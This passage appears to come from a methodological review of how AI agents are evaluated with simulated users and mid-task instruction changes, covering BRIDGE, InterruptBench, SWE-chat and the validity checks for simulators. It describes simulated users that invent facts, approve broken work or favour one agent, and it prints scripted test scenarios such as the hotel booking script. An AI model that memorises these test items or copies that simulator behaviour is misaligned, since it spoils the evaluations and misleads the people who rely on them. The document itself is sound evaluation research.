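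The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 40 scenarios and BRIDGE's designers set the criteria, but the gap is too large to dismiss. One drawback of BRIDGE is that a typical conversation of nine exchanges needs about 17 calls to the simulator's language model.

On 200 matched cases, chat models passed 43.5% when templates delivered the scenario's facts and 36.5% when BRIDGE did. Chen and colleagues conclude that plainly stated facts make the test easier, but BRIDGE had failed the fidelity check in 5 of 40 scenarios, so part of the gap may come from facts it omitted or distorted. A tester who needs one sentence delivered exactly, such as the one that changes the request, can still take it from a template and have a model write the rest.

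### Difficult users and possible tasks

Real users also ramble, lose patience and contradict themselves. A simulated user can do the same, but only if a competent agent could still finish the task. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts with a cooperative user and adds one or more of four behaviors: asking for services that the agent's tools can't provide, wandering off the subject, getting angry about failures and delays, and sending curt and unfinished messages.

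Several safeguards keep the task possible. A program divides the goal into pieces of information and tracks which ones the user has sent. If the user tries to leave too early, another call to a language model adds the missing pieces to the message. A separate check prevents the user from leaving while the agent still has work to do, such as just after the user has approved a booking. To imitate a message sent by accident, the program cuts off an ordinary message at a random point and marks the lost details as unsent, so the user will give them again. The task doesn't depend on fulfilling impossible requests. For example, a traveller may ask for a window seat that the booking tool can't reserve, but the agent can decline and still book the train.

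Shim and colleagues compared this modular design with a user whose prompt described the difficult behaviors. They gave each difficult user two behaviors at once and used GPT-4.1-mini as the agent on MultiWOZ tasks. The agent completed about 93% of tasks with a cooperative user, 85% to 92% with the prompted difficult user and 76% to 86% with the modular one. Both difficult users usually gave all the necessary information on the first attempt, at similar rates, so missing information is unlikely to explain the larger drop with the modular user.

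The researchers repeat any run in which a checker finds that the simulated user left out a piece of information, which can discard valid runs. Of 1,230 conversations, 37 failed the check. In 18 of these, the user had said everything, but the checker had failed to connect, for example, "Wi-Fi" with "internet". In ten more, the user had left out a conditional instruction because mentioning it would have been unnatural. For example, if the agent has already booked the requested flight, the user has no reason to say what to do if that flight is full. A test with conditional changes therefore needs a status for "condition not met", or it will keep repeating valid runs until the condition is met.

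Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, apply a stricter check to difficult users. The simulated user must give all the required information, sound natural, stay consistent, make progress, avoid excessive repetition and genuinely pursue the goal. On τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-5.4-nano as the agent, an ordinary user passed this check on the first attempt in 86% of conversations. The four hand-written difficult users, taken from Shim and colleagues, passed in 46% to 64%. Sharma and colleagues discard conversations that fail the check and retry the task, up to 15 times. This keeps faulty simulations out of the score, but it may also remove the exchanges that are hardest for both the user and the agent, so a tester should report how many runs were discarded.

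Their simulator can also plan a mistake for the user to make, and its tracker has a separate "user error" status. A tester could use both to script a revision in which the user gives a wrong date and later corrects it, because the tracker would mark the wrong date as deliberate.

Contradictions need more care, because the simulator may resolve them by changing the task. In one scenario from Chen and colleagues, a parent has to choose a children's camp that costs less than 500 yuan and doesn't clash with a Saturday swimming lesson. Only Camp Gamma qualifies, but the script has the parent choose Camp Beta. The prompt-only user removed the conflict by moving the lesson and raising the budget. The preassigned-action user called Gamma the only option and then abruptly chose Beta. With BRIDGE, the parent mentioned a neighbor's good experience with Beta and then chose it, but the budget and the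 lesson stayed the same, so the right answer was still Gamma. The tester has to decide beforehand which statement prevails, and the simulated user must not change that decision.

### A script for one revision

Suppose a user wants the best-rated hotel in the old town for under €150 a night, for two people from 12 to 14 May. The revision moves the search to the airport area. The tester has checked that the best-rated hotel within the budget differs between the two areas.

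The simulated user starts with the old town, the price limit, the number of guests and the dates. The program keeps the new location out of the language model's instructions until the change is due, so the model can't mention it early. The message announcing the change is a fixed sentence. The model only recognises the agent's questions and chooses from a few prepared answers.

The harness sends the change after the agent has received search results for the original town but before it books. By then the agent has a shortlist to discard. If the agent asks for permission to book before this trigger fires, the harness sends the change instead of an answer and records that it used the backup trigger. If the agent books without asking, it has to undo the booking as well as revise its plan, and the tester should count that run separately.

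| Situation | What the user says |
|---|---|
| The run begins | "Please book the best-rated hotel in the old town for under €150 a night, for two people, 12 to 14 May." |
| Before the change, the agent asks about the area | "In the old town, please." |
| The trigger fires | "Actually, I'd rather be near the airport. Everything else stays the same." |
| After the change, the agent asks whether the hotel should be in the old town | "No, near the airport." |
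| The agent asks whether to book a hotel without saying where it is | "Yes, if it fits everything I've asked for." |
| The agent asks for a detail the user doesn't have | "I don't know, sorry." |

The answer about the old town repeats the change, which may help an agent that missed it the first time. The tester should record whether the agent needed this reminder. The answer about booking is deliberately neutral. A real user might look up the hotel and object, but a simulated user who did so would be doing the agent's checking for it.

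Two existing benchmarks offer useful prohibitions for the rest of the script. In *RealCLI* (2026), the simulated user may not change the goal, reveal withheld information early, describe parts of the environment that it couldn't know about, or do the agent's work. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), it may use only its private facts and the conversation, and it can't see the agent's tool calls. A test of instruction changes has to make one exception to the ban on changing the goal. Otherwise, the hotel user must never:

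- mention the airport before the trigger fires;
- accept the old town after the change;
- alter the price limit, the dates or the number of guests;
- name a suitable hotel or suggest a search filter;
- claim to have seen the booking site or to have made the booking;
- add a second change;
- end the conversation before the change has reached the agent.

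## Checking the simulated user against its script and against real users

The verifier doesn't check what the user said during the task. If the simulated hotel guest forgets to mention the airport, the agent books the best hotel in the old town and fails, although it followed every instruction it received. The user's mistake can also help the agent. If the guest asks for the airport in the first message, the request doesn't change later, so an agent that can't adapt will pass.

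It isn't always clear whether the agent or the simulated user is at fault. Sharma and colleagues describe a run in which a simulated user booked a restaurant table in Cambridge for noon on Sunday. The user's next task was to find a train, and it wrote, "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" The agent cancelled the table and booked a new one for Monday at 17:00. They present this as an agent failure, but the message never mentioned a train and looked like a change to the booking, so a person might have misread it too.

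A simulated user who contradicts an earlier request has usually made a mistake, unless the test calls for a change of course, in which case some contradictions are intended. Suppose one guest moves the hotel search from the old town to the airport and another raises the price limit from €150 to €200. Both look like a change of mind in the transcript, but only the first is in the script. An agent that books a €180 hotel for the second guest fails the test even though it followed the guest's instructions. To tell scripted changes from mistakes, a checker needs both the transcript and the script, including when the change was due.

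### How often simulated users go off script

Kim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *PIPA*, read 50 conversations from the airline tasks of τ-bench and compared every user message with the user's instructions. GPT-4o played the user. In 11 of the 50 conversations, it departed from its instructions in one of four ways:

- **Lack of initiative.** A user had asked for particular seats. The agent left them out when it asked the user to confirm the booking, and the user didn't bring them up again.
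- **Contradicting the instructions.** One user was supposed to have forgotten its reservation number but made up several when the agent insisted on having one. Another should have changed its payment method once the cost passed $100 and didn't.
- **Missing details.** A user never asked for an extra carry-on bag, even when the agent offered further help. Another was supposed to change the subject after three agent messages and did so much later.
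- **Misinterpretation.** Some users didn't realise that the name in their instructions was also their user ID.

Not every departure made the task fail. With only 50 conversations, the true rate could plausibly be between 13% and 35%. Newer models may also do better than GPT-4o.

The late change of subject is the most worrying of these errors for a test of instruction changes. By then the agent may have no unfinished plan to abandon, and the final result would not show this. But the silence about the seats could be what a tester wants, since the user shouldn't do the agent's checking for it.

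Kim and colleagues also tried using a language model to find the errors. It missed many that human readers had found.

### Consistency, coverage and behaviour

Reading every conversation takes a lot of work, so most testers still use a model for at least some of the checking. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for simulating customers, uses a model to judge whether each user message fits the user's task (goal consistency), the user's described preferences and personality (profile consistency), and the information available to the user, such as a shop's web pages (knowledge consistency). Lu and colleagues tested three versions of their simulator with two language models and two customer-service agents, and all the scores were between 92% and 100%.

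Human annotators rated the simulated user's goal consistency lower than the model did. For one version of the simulator, talking to the agent of an online education service, the model rated 99.7% of single messages as consistent with the user's goal. Two annotators rated whole conversations on a scale from 1 to 3, where 2 meant that the user mostly followed the goal but made minor slips. Their average was 2.16. Judging conversations instead of messages explains little of the gap, because if 99.7% of messages were consistent, about 97% of ten-message conversations should contain no slips. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so their average is uncertain.

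Consistency also says little about whether the user gave the agent everything it needed, since a user who says almost nothing contradicts almost nothing. Sharma and colleagues therefore check coverage. For a goal g, they list the items of information i₁ to iₘ that the agent needs. In a conversation τ, cov(i, τ) is 1 if the user states or explicitly confirms item i, and 0 if the user never does. Coverage is then

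C_info(τ, g) = cov(i₁, τ) ∧ cov(i₂, τ) ∧ … ∧ cov(iₘ, τ),

which is 1 only if every item is covered. The hotel script has five items. In conversation A below, the guest follows the script. In B, the guest never gives the number of people. In C, the guest asks for the airport first and later moves to the old town.

| Required item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old town | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Under €150 a night | 1 | 1 | 1 |
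| Two people | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 to 14 May | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Near the airport | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coverage | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Coverage correctly excludes B but accepts C, because the formula ignores order. A tester of instruction changes should add two conditions: the new value first appears in the message meant to announce it, and the user never asks for the old value after that. If the announcement is a fixed sentence, a program can check the first condition from the log without a judge.

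The validity check also includes five yes-or-no judgements of the simulated user's behaviour, and the one on self-consistency can wrongly fail a user who follows the script. Under the published prompt, the judge must fail a user who contradicts earlier constraints, goals or booking intentions, but the judge receives only the conversation, not the script. Taken literally, this rule would reject conversation A, the only correct one of the three. It would also reject a customer in one of the study's own tasks, who is instructed to ask to return a broken chair and then choose an exchange instead. The judge should receive a list of the scripted contradictions and look only for others.

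Sharma and colleagues had two people check 100 of the model's verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the five behavioural judgements, κ between the model and each person ranged from 0.73 to 1.00. On coverage, κ was 0.34 between the model and one person, 0.74 between the model and the other, and 0.53 between the two people. The model mostly erred by rejecting conversations that people accepted. Sharma and colleagues consider this the safer kind of error, but it is safe only if the model doesn't wrongly reject more of one agent's conversations than another's.

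### Whether high scores identify good simulators

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested the scores by planting faults in simulated users. They took real sessions in which people worked with an agent on projects such as web apps and games, and had GPT-5.6 Terra play each person in a new session. Each session ran once with a normal simulated user and once with a faulty one, with the same opening message and agent. The ten faults included changing the goal, leaving out constraints, stopping early, approving broken work and favouring one agent.

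The researchers applied three existing sets of scores, from VISTA, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together. They counted a fault as detected if at least one score in the set reliably fell. VISTA's scores detected five of the ten faults, and the other two sets detected six each. None of the three detected favouritism towards one agent. SimulatorArena's scores also missed the changed goal and the removed constraints, SWE-Together's missed the changed goal, and VISTA's missed the removed constraints.

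Some scores even rose when simulated users approved broken work. Zhou and colleagues compared groups of 100 sessions with normal users to groups with users who had this fault. Even the VISTA score that did best on this fault ranked the faulty group higher about 99% of the time, probably because a user who is happy with everything has few chances to contradict its script. In a test of instruction changes, a simulated guest with this fault would ask for a hotel near the airport and then accept one in the old town.

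One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is more debatable. A real user wanted to start a YouTube channel and settled on alternate history, while the simulated user chose internet mysteries. VISTA's goal-consistency score was a perfect 1.00, but their judge recorded a major departure from the goal. The real user had started without a topic and picked one that the agent suggested, so a different choice in a conversation with a different agent seems reasonable. Testers have to decide in advance which choices the script fixes and which the simulated user may make.

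Zhou and colleagues' own set of scores detected all ten faults, though they designed the scores and the faults together. The scores were much worse at telling individual faulty sessions from normal ones. For the five faults that concern a single user's goal, constraints or manner, the best score ranked a random normal session above a random faulty one only 62% of the time. A threshold strict enough to exclude 95% of the faulty sessions kept only 10% of the normal ones. Such scores can help to compare simulators, but they are a poor basis for discarding individual sessions.

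A simulator can also behave more like real users yet rank agents less accurately. Of six simulators tested on 351 real sessions, SimulatorArena's produced the ranking of nine agents closest to the one derived from real users' reactions, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The simulator with the best overall score behaved more like real users, but its rank correlation was only 0.44.

### How real users correct an agent

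*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of sessions between software developers and coding agents. The developers had installed a logging tool called Entire and published their logs in public code repositories. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages. In sessions with Claude Code, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken.

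Most of this does not involve users changing their minds. Even a "correction" in this scheme may supply a missing fact, point out the agent's mistake or change the requirements. Sessions in which the user changed the overall goal have a separate label, "mind changer", and made up 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. The most common type of user kept the same goal and corrected details.

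The logs record interruptions directly, but models assigned the other labels. For 79 of 100 messages that people had also labelled, the model was right about whether the user was pushing back, and for 67 it was right about the kind of pushback. The model that labelled users was right in 69 of 100 sessions. The developers were volunteers and early adopters, and about 16% of sessions came from Entire's own repository. Sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely never reached the dataset, so it may well lack some of the worst cases of agents ignoring a correction.

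Lv, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaForge*, analysed 16,000 sessions and found that users signalled an error in 38.7% of the sessions with more than one user message. A quarter of the sessions came from SWE-chat, so this is not independent confirmation. Another quarter came from a public collection of computer-use records, and half from the logs of an internal assistant whose users had agreed to take part.

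Lv and colleagues counted errors by searching for words and phrases such as "wrong", "error", "fix" and "try again". This method would count "Now fix the login page" even if it were a new task, and would miss "I'd rather be near the airport". They also report a rate of 2.0% for sessions with a single user message, although their method is supposed to count only messages after the first. Their error rate is best read as a rough estimate of how often people complain, and is weak evidence of how often they change their minds.

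The two studies also use different units. Among PersonaForge sessions with several user messages, the median had ten. If users pushed back on 46% of turns throughout, nearly every session of that length would contain a complaint. The tasks differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the definitions.

SWE-chat offers clearer guidance on timing. Users pushed back after a turn about ten times as often as they interrupted one. A test that delivers a change after the agent has submitted its work, as in Tack and colleagues, therefore represents a more common situation than one that sends a message during the work. Interruptions were especially common when the agent had finished planning and was about to act. The tool call that ends planning came last in 14.7% of interrupted turns but made up only 0.1% of all tool calls. A tester could deliver a change at this point, but the test would probably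 be easier than one that interrupts halfway through an edit, because the agent would have little to undo besides its outdated plan.

Real messages are also worded less helpfully. The synthetic changes described so far mostly state the new requirement plainly, and some begin with "Actually" or "Wait". Real users often describe what has gone wrong and leave the agent to work out what to do. In one of Zhou and colleagues' sessions, a user who wanted an on-screen gunsight for a game complained that "its just like not updating". When Terra simulated this user, it named the faulty line of code and explained how to fix it. Terra's messages contained code about 3.5 times as often as real users' messages did.

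An interruption doesn't always contain a new instruction. One developer in SWE-chat asked an agent to change a README file, the text that introduces a software project. When the agent started running installation commands, the developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word. A test that only changes requirements would miss this case, where the agent should return to the original task.

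These examples suggest that an agent may score higher on clearly announced changes than it would with real users, though they aren't a measured comparison of real and synthetic wording. A tester can check this by running the same change again with vaguer wording, and should report the two results separately.

### Excluding and rerunning conversations

Sharma and colleagues discard invalid conversations and try again, but the agent can affect whether a conversation is valid. In τ-bench's retail tasks, the same simulated angry customer passed the validity check on the first attempt in 46% of conversations when the agent was GPT-5.4-nano and in 94% when it was Kimi K2.6. If an agent ignores a message, the simulated user may have to repeat it, and the check may then reject the conversation because the user repeated itself.

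Suppose two agents each pass 60 of 100 conversations, and the check removes 20 failures in which the first agent annoyed the user but none of the second agent's failures. The first agent then scores 60 out of 80, or 75%, while the second still scores 60%.

The following rules reduce this risk:

1. Write down the grounds for exclusion before the first run. Whoever applies them should see the script and the conversation but not the agent's name or the verifier's result.
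2. Exclude a conversation if the user broke the script without being pushed into it, for example by mentioning the airport too early or changing the price limit. Keep it if the user only repeated an instruction that the agent had ignored.
3. Check successful runs as carefully as failed ones. A tester who looks for simulator errors only among failures will raise every score, and will raise it most for the agents that fail most.
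4. Rerun the whole conversation from the same starting point, with the same limit on attempts for every agent. If the run belongs to a pair, with and without the change, rerun both.
5. If one agent has no valid conversation for a task when the limit is reached, leave that task out of the main comparison for all agents and report how often this happened to each.
6. Have people read a random sample of accepted and rejected conversations from every agent, since model judges miss errors and also reject valid runs.
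7. Report the number of exclusions for each agent, along with the score if all its excluded runs had failed and the score if they had all passed. For the first agent in the example, that range is 60% to 80%, which includes the second agent's 60%, so the exclusions alone could account for its apparent lead.

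## Interrupting a replayed run: web navigation

Zou and colleagues' InterruptBench tests agents that operate websites. A simulated user interrupts the agent with one prewritten message and answers no questions, so it can't stray from its script. The benchmark's 165 tasks come from WebArena-Lite, a human-checked selection from the larger WebArena benchmark. WebArena runs its own copies of a shop, the shop's administration pages, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a map, so a tester can reset them after each run.

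Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote every task in three ways, as an addition, a revision and a retraction, and people checked the results. For example, one task asks for a shop's three best-selling products in January 2023. The illustrative wording below shows what its three versions might look like.

| Change | Opening request | Message during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | "What are the three best-selling products?" | "For January 2023, please." |
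| Revision | "What were the three best-selling products in February 2023?" | "Sorry, I meant January." |
| Retraction | "What were the three best-selling products under $50 in January 2023?" | "Never mind the price." |

The rewritten tasks had to meet three constraints. The opening request and the message together had to mean the same as the original task, so that its answer key still applied. The message had to sound like something a real user would write. It also had to meet the necessity condition. The retraction above would fail this condition if the three best-selling products all cost less than $50.

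### Replaying the first part of a run

The test has four steps:

1. The model works on the opening request until it finishes or runs out of actions, and the harness records what it does. This is the baseline run.
2. The harness repeats the recorded actions on a fresh copy of the website, up to a set share of the run's length. The default is 60%.
3. The user's message arrives, and the model continues from there.
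4. The verifier checks both runs against the final request, although the model never received the message in the baseline run.

If the baseline run took 20 actions, the message comes after the twelfth. Both runs are identical up to that point, so an early mistake can't make one look better than the other. The tester can move the message earlier or later without writing a new task.

But an agent that has taken 60% of its actions may not have done 60% of the work. An agent that gets stuck produces a long recording, and the message may arrive while it is still stuck. Gan, He and colleagues studied the same 165 tasks without interruptions in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026). They read 102 failed runs by GPT 5.5 and found that 32 had failed mainly because the agent kept scrolling up and down. Two models interrupted at 60% may therefore have done very different amounts of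 useful work.

The harness comes from *WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025). At each step, the model receives a simplified version of the current page and a list of its past actions. A short placeholder replaces the text of every earlier page. When the message arrives, the agent can see what it clicked and typed, but it has to revisit an earlier page to check its contents unless it noted them. It can't ask the user anything, because the available actions only operate the browser or end the run with an answer. Depending on the task, the verifier compares the answer with the expected text, compares the final web address with the correct one, or runs a script to check whether the agent made the required change to the site.

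### Measuring success after the message

Zou and colleagues plot a success curve, SR(k), which gives the share of tasks the agent has solved within k actions of the message. For N tasks, let sᵢ be 1 if the agent solves task i and 0 if it doesn't, and let aᵢ be the number of actions it takes after the message. Then

SR(k) = (1/N) · (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1 and aᵢ ≤ k).

Suppose an agent solves three of four tasks, after 3, 8 and 12 actions. SR(5) is 25%, SR(10) is 50%, and SR(k) stays at 75% from the twelfth action on. The curve levels off at the share of tasks the agent can solve at all, and a steeper rise means it solves them in fewer actions. Navigation before the message doesn't count towards k.

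They also compare each interrupted run with its baseline run, which gives four possible outcomes. A task is "gained" if only the interrupted run succeeds and "lost" if only the baseline run does. Otherwise the agent solves it both ways or fails it both ways. These are the counts for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models:

| Outcome | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
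| Gained | 70 | 86 | 41 |
| Lost | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Solved both ways | 21 | 3 | 44 |
| Failed both ways | 73 | 75 | 74 |
| Total solved without the message | 22 | 4 | 50 |
| Total solved with the message | 91 | 89 | 85 |

Opus solved 91 of 165 tasks (55%) when it received a message adding to its instructions, and 22 without the message.

The appendix to the study reverses two of the labels, so anyone who takes it literally would conclude that interruptions ruin most runs. In the main text, "F/S" means that the baseline run failed and the interrupted run succeeded, but the appendix defines it the other way round. The main text must be right, because under the appendix's definition Opus would have solved 89 revision tasks without learning of the correction and only four after learning of it. The lengths of the runs also support the main text. Claude Haiku 4.5's interrupted runs on its two "S/F"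 revision tasks averaged exactly 30 actions, which suggests that it ran out of actions and failed.

### Three kinds of change, nearly the same result

With the message, Opus's totals are almost the same for revisions and retractions, at 89 and 85 tasks, although the gain is much larger for revisions, at 86 tasks against 41. The other models show the same pattern.

| Model | Revision: solved without → with | Retraction: solved without → with | Lost, revision | Lost, retraction |
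|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 → 89 | 50 → 85 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 → 68 | 43 → 64 | 1 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 → 61 | 29 → 62 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 3 → 43 | 27 → 49 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 → 43 | 33 → 47 | 0 | 9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 → 29 | 21 → 32 | 0 | 10 |

With the message, each model's two totals differ by at most six tasks. Without it, the agent can pass far more often when the change only loosens the request. The number of tasks gained from the message therefore depends mostly on how wrong the opening request was, and is a poor measure of how hard the change was to handle.

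The number of tasks Opus fails both ways is also nearly constant, at 73, 75 and 74. If these are largely the same tasks, Opus probably can't do them however the user asks, or the verifier rejects its answers. Someone with the individual results could check the overlap by counting how many tasks appear in all three groups.

Under retraction, the six models together failed 45 (22%) of the 203 tasks they had solved without the message. Mistral Large 3 failed 10 of its 21. These lost tasks look like the most direct evidence that an interruption does harm. Zou and colleagues read them that way, and attribute the losses to the agent's failure to reconcile the message with its existing plan.

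But agents also fail tasks they solved in an earlier run when nobody interrupts them. Gan and colleagues ran GPT 5.5 on the 165 tasks with and without written guidance on how to use the sites. With a limit of 25 actions, the guidance raised the number of solved tasks from 57 to 63, but the agent failed 14 of the 57 it had solved without it. With a limit of 15 actions, it failed 5 of 58. The agent therefore lost between 9% and 25% of its solved tasks with no change to the request, partly because of the guidance and partly by chance. Mistral's losses look high even compared with these, though they were measured on only 21 tasks. For the other models, a tester would have to repeat the baseline run several times to tell the effect of the message from ordinary variation.

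### The old starting point stays in the form

The Randyland example shows that an agent can take in a message and still act on the old request. When the user changed the trip's starting point to Randyland, the agent had already entered downtown Pittsburgh and clicked "Go" to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University.

In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the new starting point, but it leaves downtown Pittsburgh in the "From" field. The site calculates routes from its form and has no access to the conversation, so it keeps showing times for the old trip. The page shows no error, and the times are correct for the route in the form. The agent now only has to subtract one time from the other, and it will get a plausible answer based on the wrong starting point.

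In the successful run, the agent corrects the field without having to start over, because the directions page is still open and the destination is still right.

The agent in the failed run had all the information it needed. Its history included both the new message and its own action of typing the old starting point, but it didn't realise that the message had made that entry obsolete. Text from an old plan can therefore remain in a form field even after the model has restated the request correctly, and a tester who reads only the model's replies could easily miss it.

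This is one example, chosen to illustrate the problem. Zou and colleagues conclude that even capable agents often continue with outdated assumptions, but the four outcomes can't show how often. A run that fails after the message may have failed for the same reasons as an uninterrupted run. Gan and colleagues examined 102 uninterrupted failures and found causes including endless scrolling, answers given too early, badly formed actions and forms the agent never submitted. Low scores on the map tasks are also weak evidence of stale form fields. Opus solved 31% of them when the message came at the default point, but OpenAI's o3 solved just 38.5% in the tests by Wei and colleagues, where it had the full request from the start.

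Counting how often agents follow an outdated plan would take little extra work. For each task, the tester could list the fields and filters that depend on the changed detail, then record their values when the agent gives its answer. If one still has its old value, such as the original starting point, the agent has worked from the old request, regardless of what it wrote about the new one.

### What the gain measures

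In the baseline run, the agent works from a request that is incomplete, mistaken or too strict, and the verifier checks its result against the correct request. The baseline therefore shows how the agent performs when it never learns what the user wants. Opus solved 69 more tasks with the added message than without it, a gain of 42 percentage points. This gain reflects the value of the missing information, but it does not measure how much receiving that information mid-run hurts performance.

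To measure that cost, the tester needs a third run, in which the agent has the full request from the start. If S stands for the number of tasks solved in each kind of run, then

value of the information = S(message) − S(no message),
cost of the interruption = S(full request) − S(message).

For Opus under addition, the first difference is 91 − 22 = 69. The second is unknown, because Zou and colleagues report no run with the full request. If Opus would have solved 95 tasks with the full request, the interruption reduced its total by only 4. If it would have solved 130, the interruption reduced its total by 39, and most of the 73 tasks it failed both ways were within its ability.

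Scores from other studies don't show what Opus would have scored without the interruption, because scores depend heavily on the model and the harness. On the same 165 tasks, Wei and colleagues measured 39.4% for o3 and 36.9% for o4-mini when the models had the full request. In Gan and colleagues' tests, which used a different harness, the verifier accepted at most 30.9% of GPT 5.5's runs. Opus scored higher than all of these even after an interruption.

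InterruptBench would also benefit from a different baseline. A baseline failure there could mean that the agent completed the old task perfectly or that it got lost. Huang and colleagues judge their uninterrupted continuation against the old request, which shows whether the agent was on course to finish that task.

The verifier rejected some runs that had succeeded. When Gan and colleagues reviewed GPT 5.5's failures by hand, they found 9 to 14 tasks in each of four settings that the agent had solved, or 8% to 11% of the runs the verifier had rejected. A typical cause was a correct answer in the wrong format. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found a higher rate in a small sample from the full WebArena benchmark, where 5 of 23 rejected runs had succeeded. At these rates, between 6 and 16 of the 74 addition tasks that Opus failed after the message may have been successes.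 Gan and colleagues reviewed only failures, so they couldn't measure how many wrong answers the verifier accepted.

The models are also out of date. An agent in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) completed 73.9% of the 812 tasks in WebArena-Verified, another version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol each completed 62.3% of the newer tasks in *WebArena-Pro* (2026). These are scores on ordinary tasks, so they suggest that today's agents would fail fewer tasks both ways, but they don't show whether today's agents are better at abandoning an old plan.

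### Several messages in one run

Zou and colleagues also interrupted agents up to three times, with each message supplying another piece of necessary information. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 165. The last column repeats the earlier experiment's totals for a single revision.

| Model | No message | One | Two | Three | Single revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 35 | 60 | 69 | 89 |
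| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 25 | 55 | 68 | 68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 32 | 55 | 64 | 61 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7 | 19 | 31 | 39 | 43 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8 | 20 | 35 | 34 | 43 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 29 |

Scores generally rose as agents received more messages, which Zou and colleagues take as a sign that updates help agents complete long tasks. The rise largely follows from the design, since an agent with only one of three necessary details will usually fail and will do better once it has the rest. It doesn't mean that agents benefit from interruptions as such.

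Opus solved 60 tasks after two messages and only nine more after the third. If all three messages were necessary, an agent with only two could pass only by a lucky guess, so the last message was probably not needed for most of the tasks Opus solved. The writing prompt specified that every message be essential, but that is much harder to achieve with three messages than with one.

DeepSeek V3.1's score fell from 35 tasks to 34 after the third message. Zou and colleagues call this an instructive case of a later update interfering with earlier ones, but a difference of one task is too small to be evidence of that.

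The last two columns better show whether repeated interruption hurts performance, because in both cases the agent ends up with the complete request. Opus solved 20 fewer tasks with three messages than with one revision, and DeepSeek solved nine fewer. The drops for Mistral and Qwen were smaller, Sonnet's total didn't change, and Haiku solved three more. The opening requests differed between the two experiments, so the number of messages isn't the only possible cause. Still, the drop for Opus is large, and a difference in how much information it received can't explain it.

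### Actions and tokens

Opus's average number of actions fell from 16.3 in the baseline runs to 12.0 in the interrupted ones under revision, and from 20.2 to 12.1 under retraction. It also generated 785 fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) per task under revision and 1,061 fewer under retraction. Zou and colleagues suggest that informative interruptions can shorten a run, although the effect varies by model. Under revision, Mistral Large 3 used about one more action and 1,146 more tokens per task.

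The savings may come from how the actions were counted. Baseline runs under retraction averaged 20.2 actions, so replaying 60% of one takes about 12. The interrupted runs averaged 12.1 actions. If that figure included the replay, Opus would have had no actions left to respond to the message, so it seems to cover only the actions after the message. Adding the replay gives about 24 actions, four more than the baseline. Under revision, the same calculation gives almost 22 actions, compared with a baseline of 16.3. On this reading, interrupted runs were longer, as expected when the agent has to redo part of its work.

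The averages also mix quick successes with long failures. After a revision, Opus took about 7 actions on the tasks it completed only with the revision and 18 on those it failed with or without it. An agent that learns the right request succeeds more often, so its average number of actions falls even if it responds to the message clumsily.

For additions, Zou and colleagues compare run lengths within each of the four outcomes. On tasks solved only in the interrupted run, Opus used 2.2 fewer actions than in the baseline, while Haiku used 6.7 more actions and about 1,800 more tokens. These figures compare successful runs with failed ones, so the tasks solved in both runs are more informative. On those tasks, the differences were small for every model, which fits the view that successful agents reuse their earlier navigation instead of starting over.

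### When the message arrives

In a further experiment, Zou and colleagues delivered the message after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the recorded run. They conclude that large models do best when the interruption comes late, because they can reuse more of their work, while smaller models do worse with late interruptions, because more outdated work hinders them. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. An asterisk marks a result identical to another model's.

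| Model | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.3 | 44.2 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6 | 29.7* | 27.9* | 24.2* |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30.3 | 29.7* | 27.9* | 24.2* |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.5 | 32.7 | 27.3 | 27.9* |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.4 | 19.4 | 21.2 | 27.9* |

Haiku and DeepSeek have the same results at 40%, 60% and 80%, and Qwen and Mistral have the same result at 80%. The scores for each of the five websites also match, so this is almost certainly a copying error. The shared figures probably belong to DeepSeek and Qwen. With the message at 60%, Haiku solved 37% of revision tasks and 38% of retraction tasks, so 27.9% would be surprisingly low for it. DeepSeek solved 26% and 30% of those tasks. The 27.9% that Qwen and Mistral share at 80% is close to Qwen's result at 60% but well above Mistral's other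 results.

Without the doubtful figures, little of the pattern remains. Haiku's steep decline disappears because only its first result is reliable. If the shared figures are DeepSeek's, its score fell by six points, or ten tasks. Opus is the only model that clearly did better with later messages, and nearly all its gain came between 20% and 40%. Sonnet, also a strong model, solved eight fewer tasks at 80% than at 20%.

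Even the result for Opus has another possible explanation. If the limit on actions applies only after the message, a later message gives the agent more actions in total, because the replayed ones don't count toward the limit. Opus might do better at 40% because the replay has already brought it to the right part of the website. A tester could check this by giving every run the same total number of actions.

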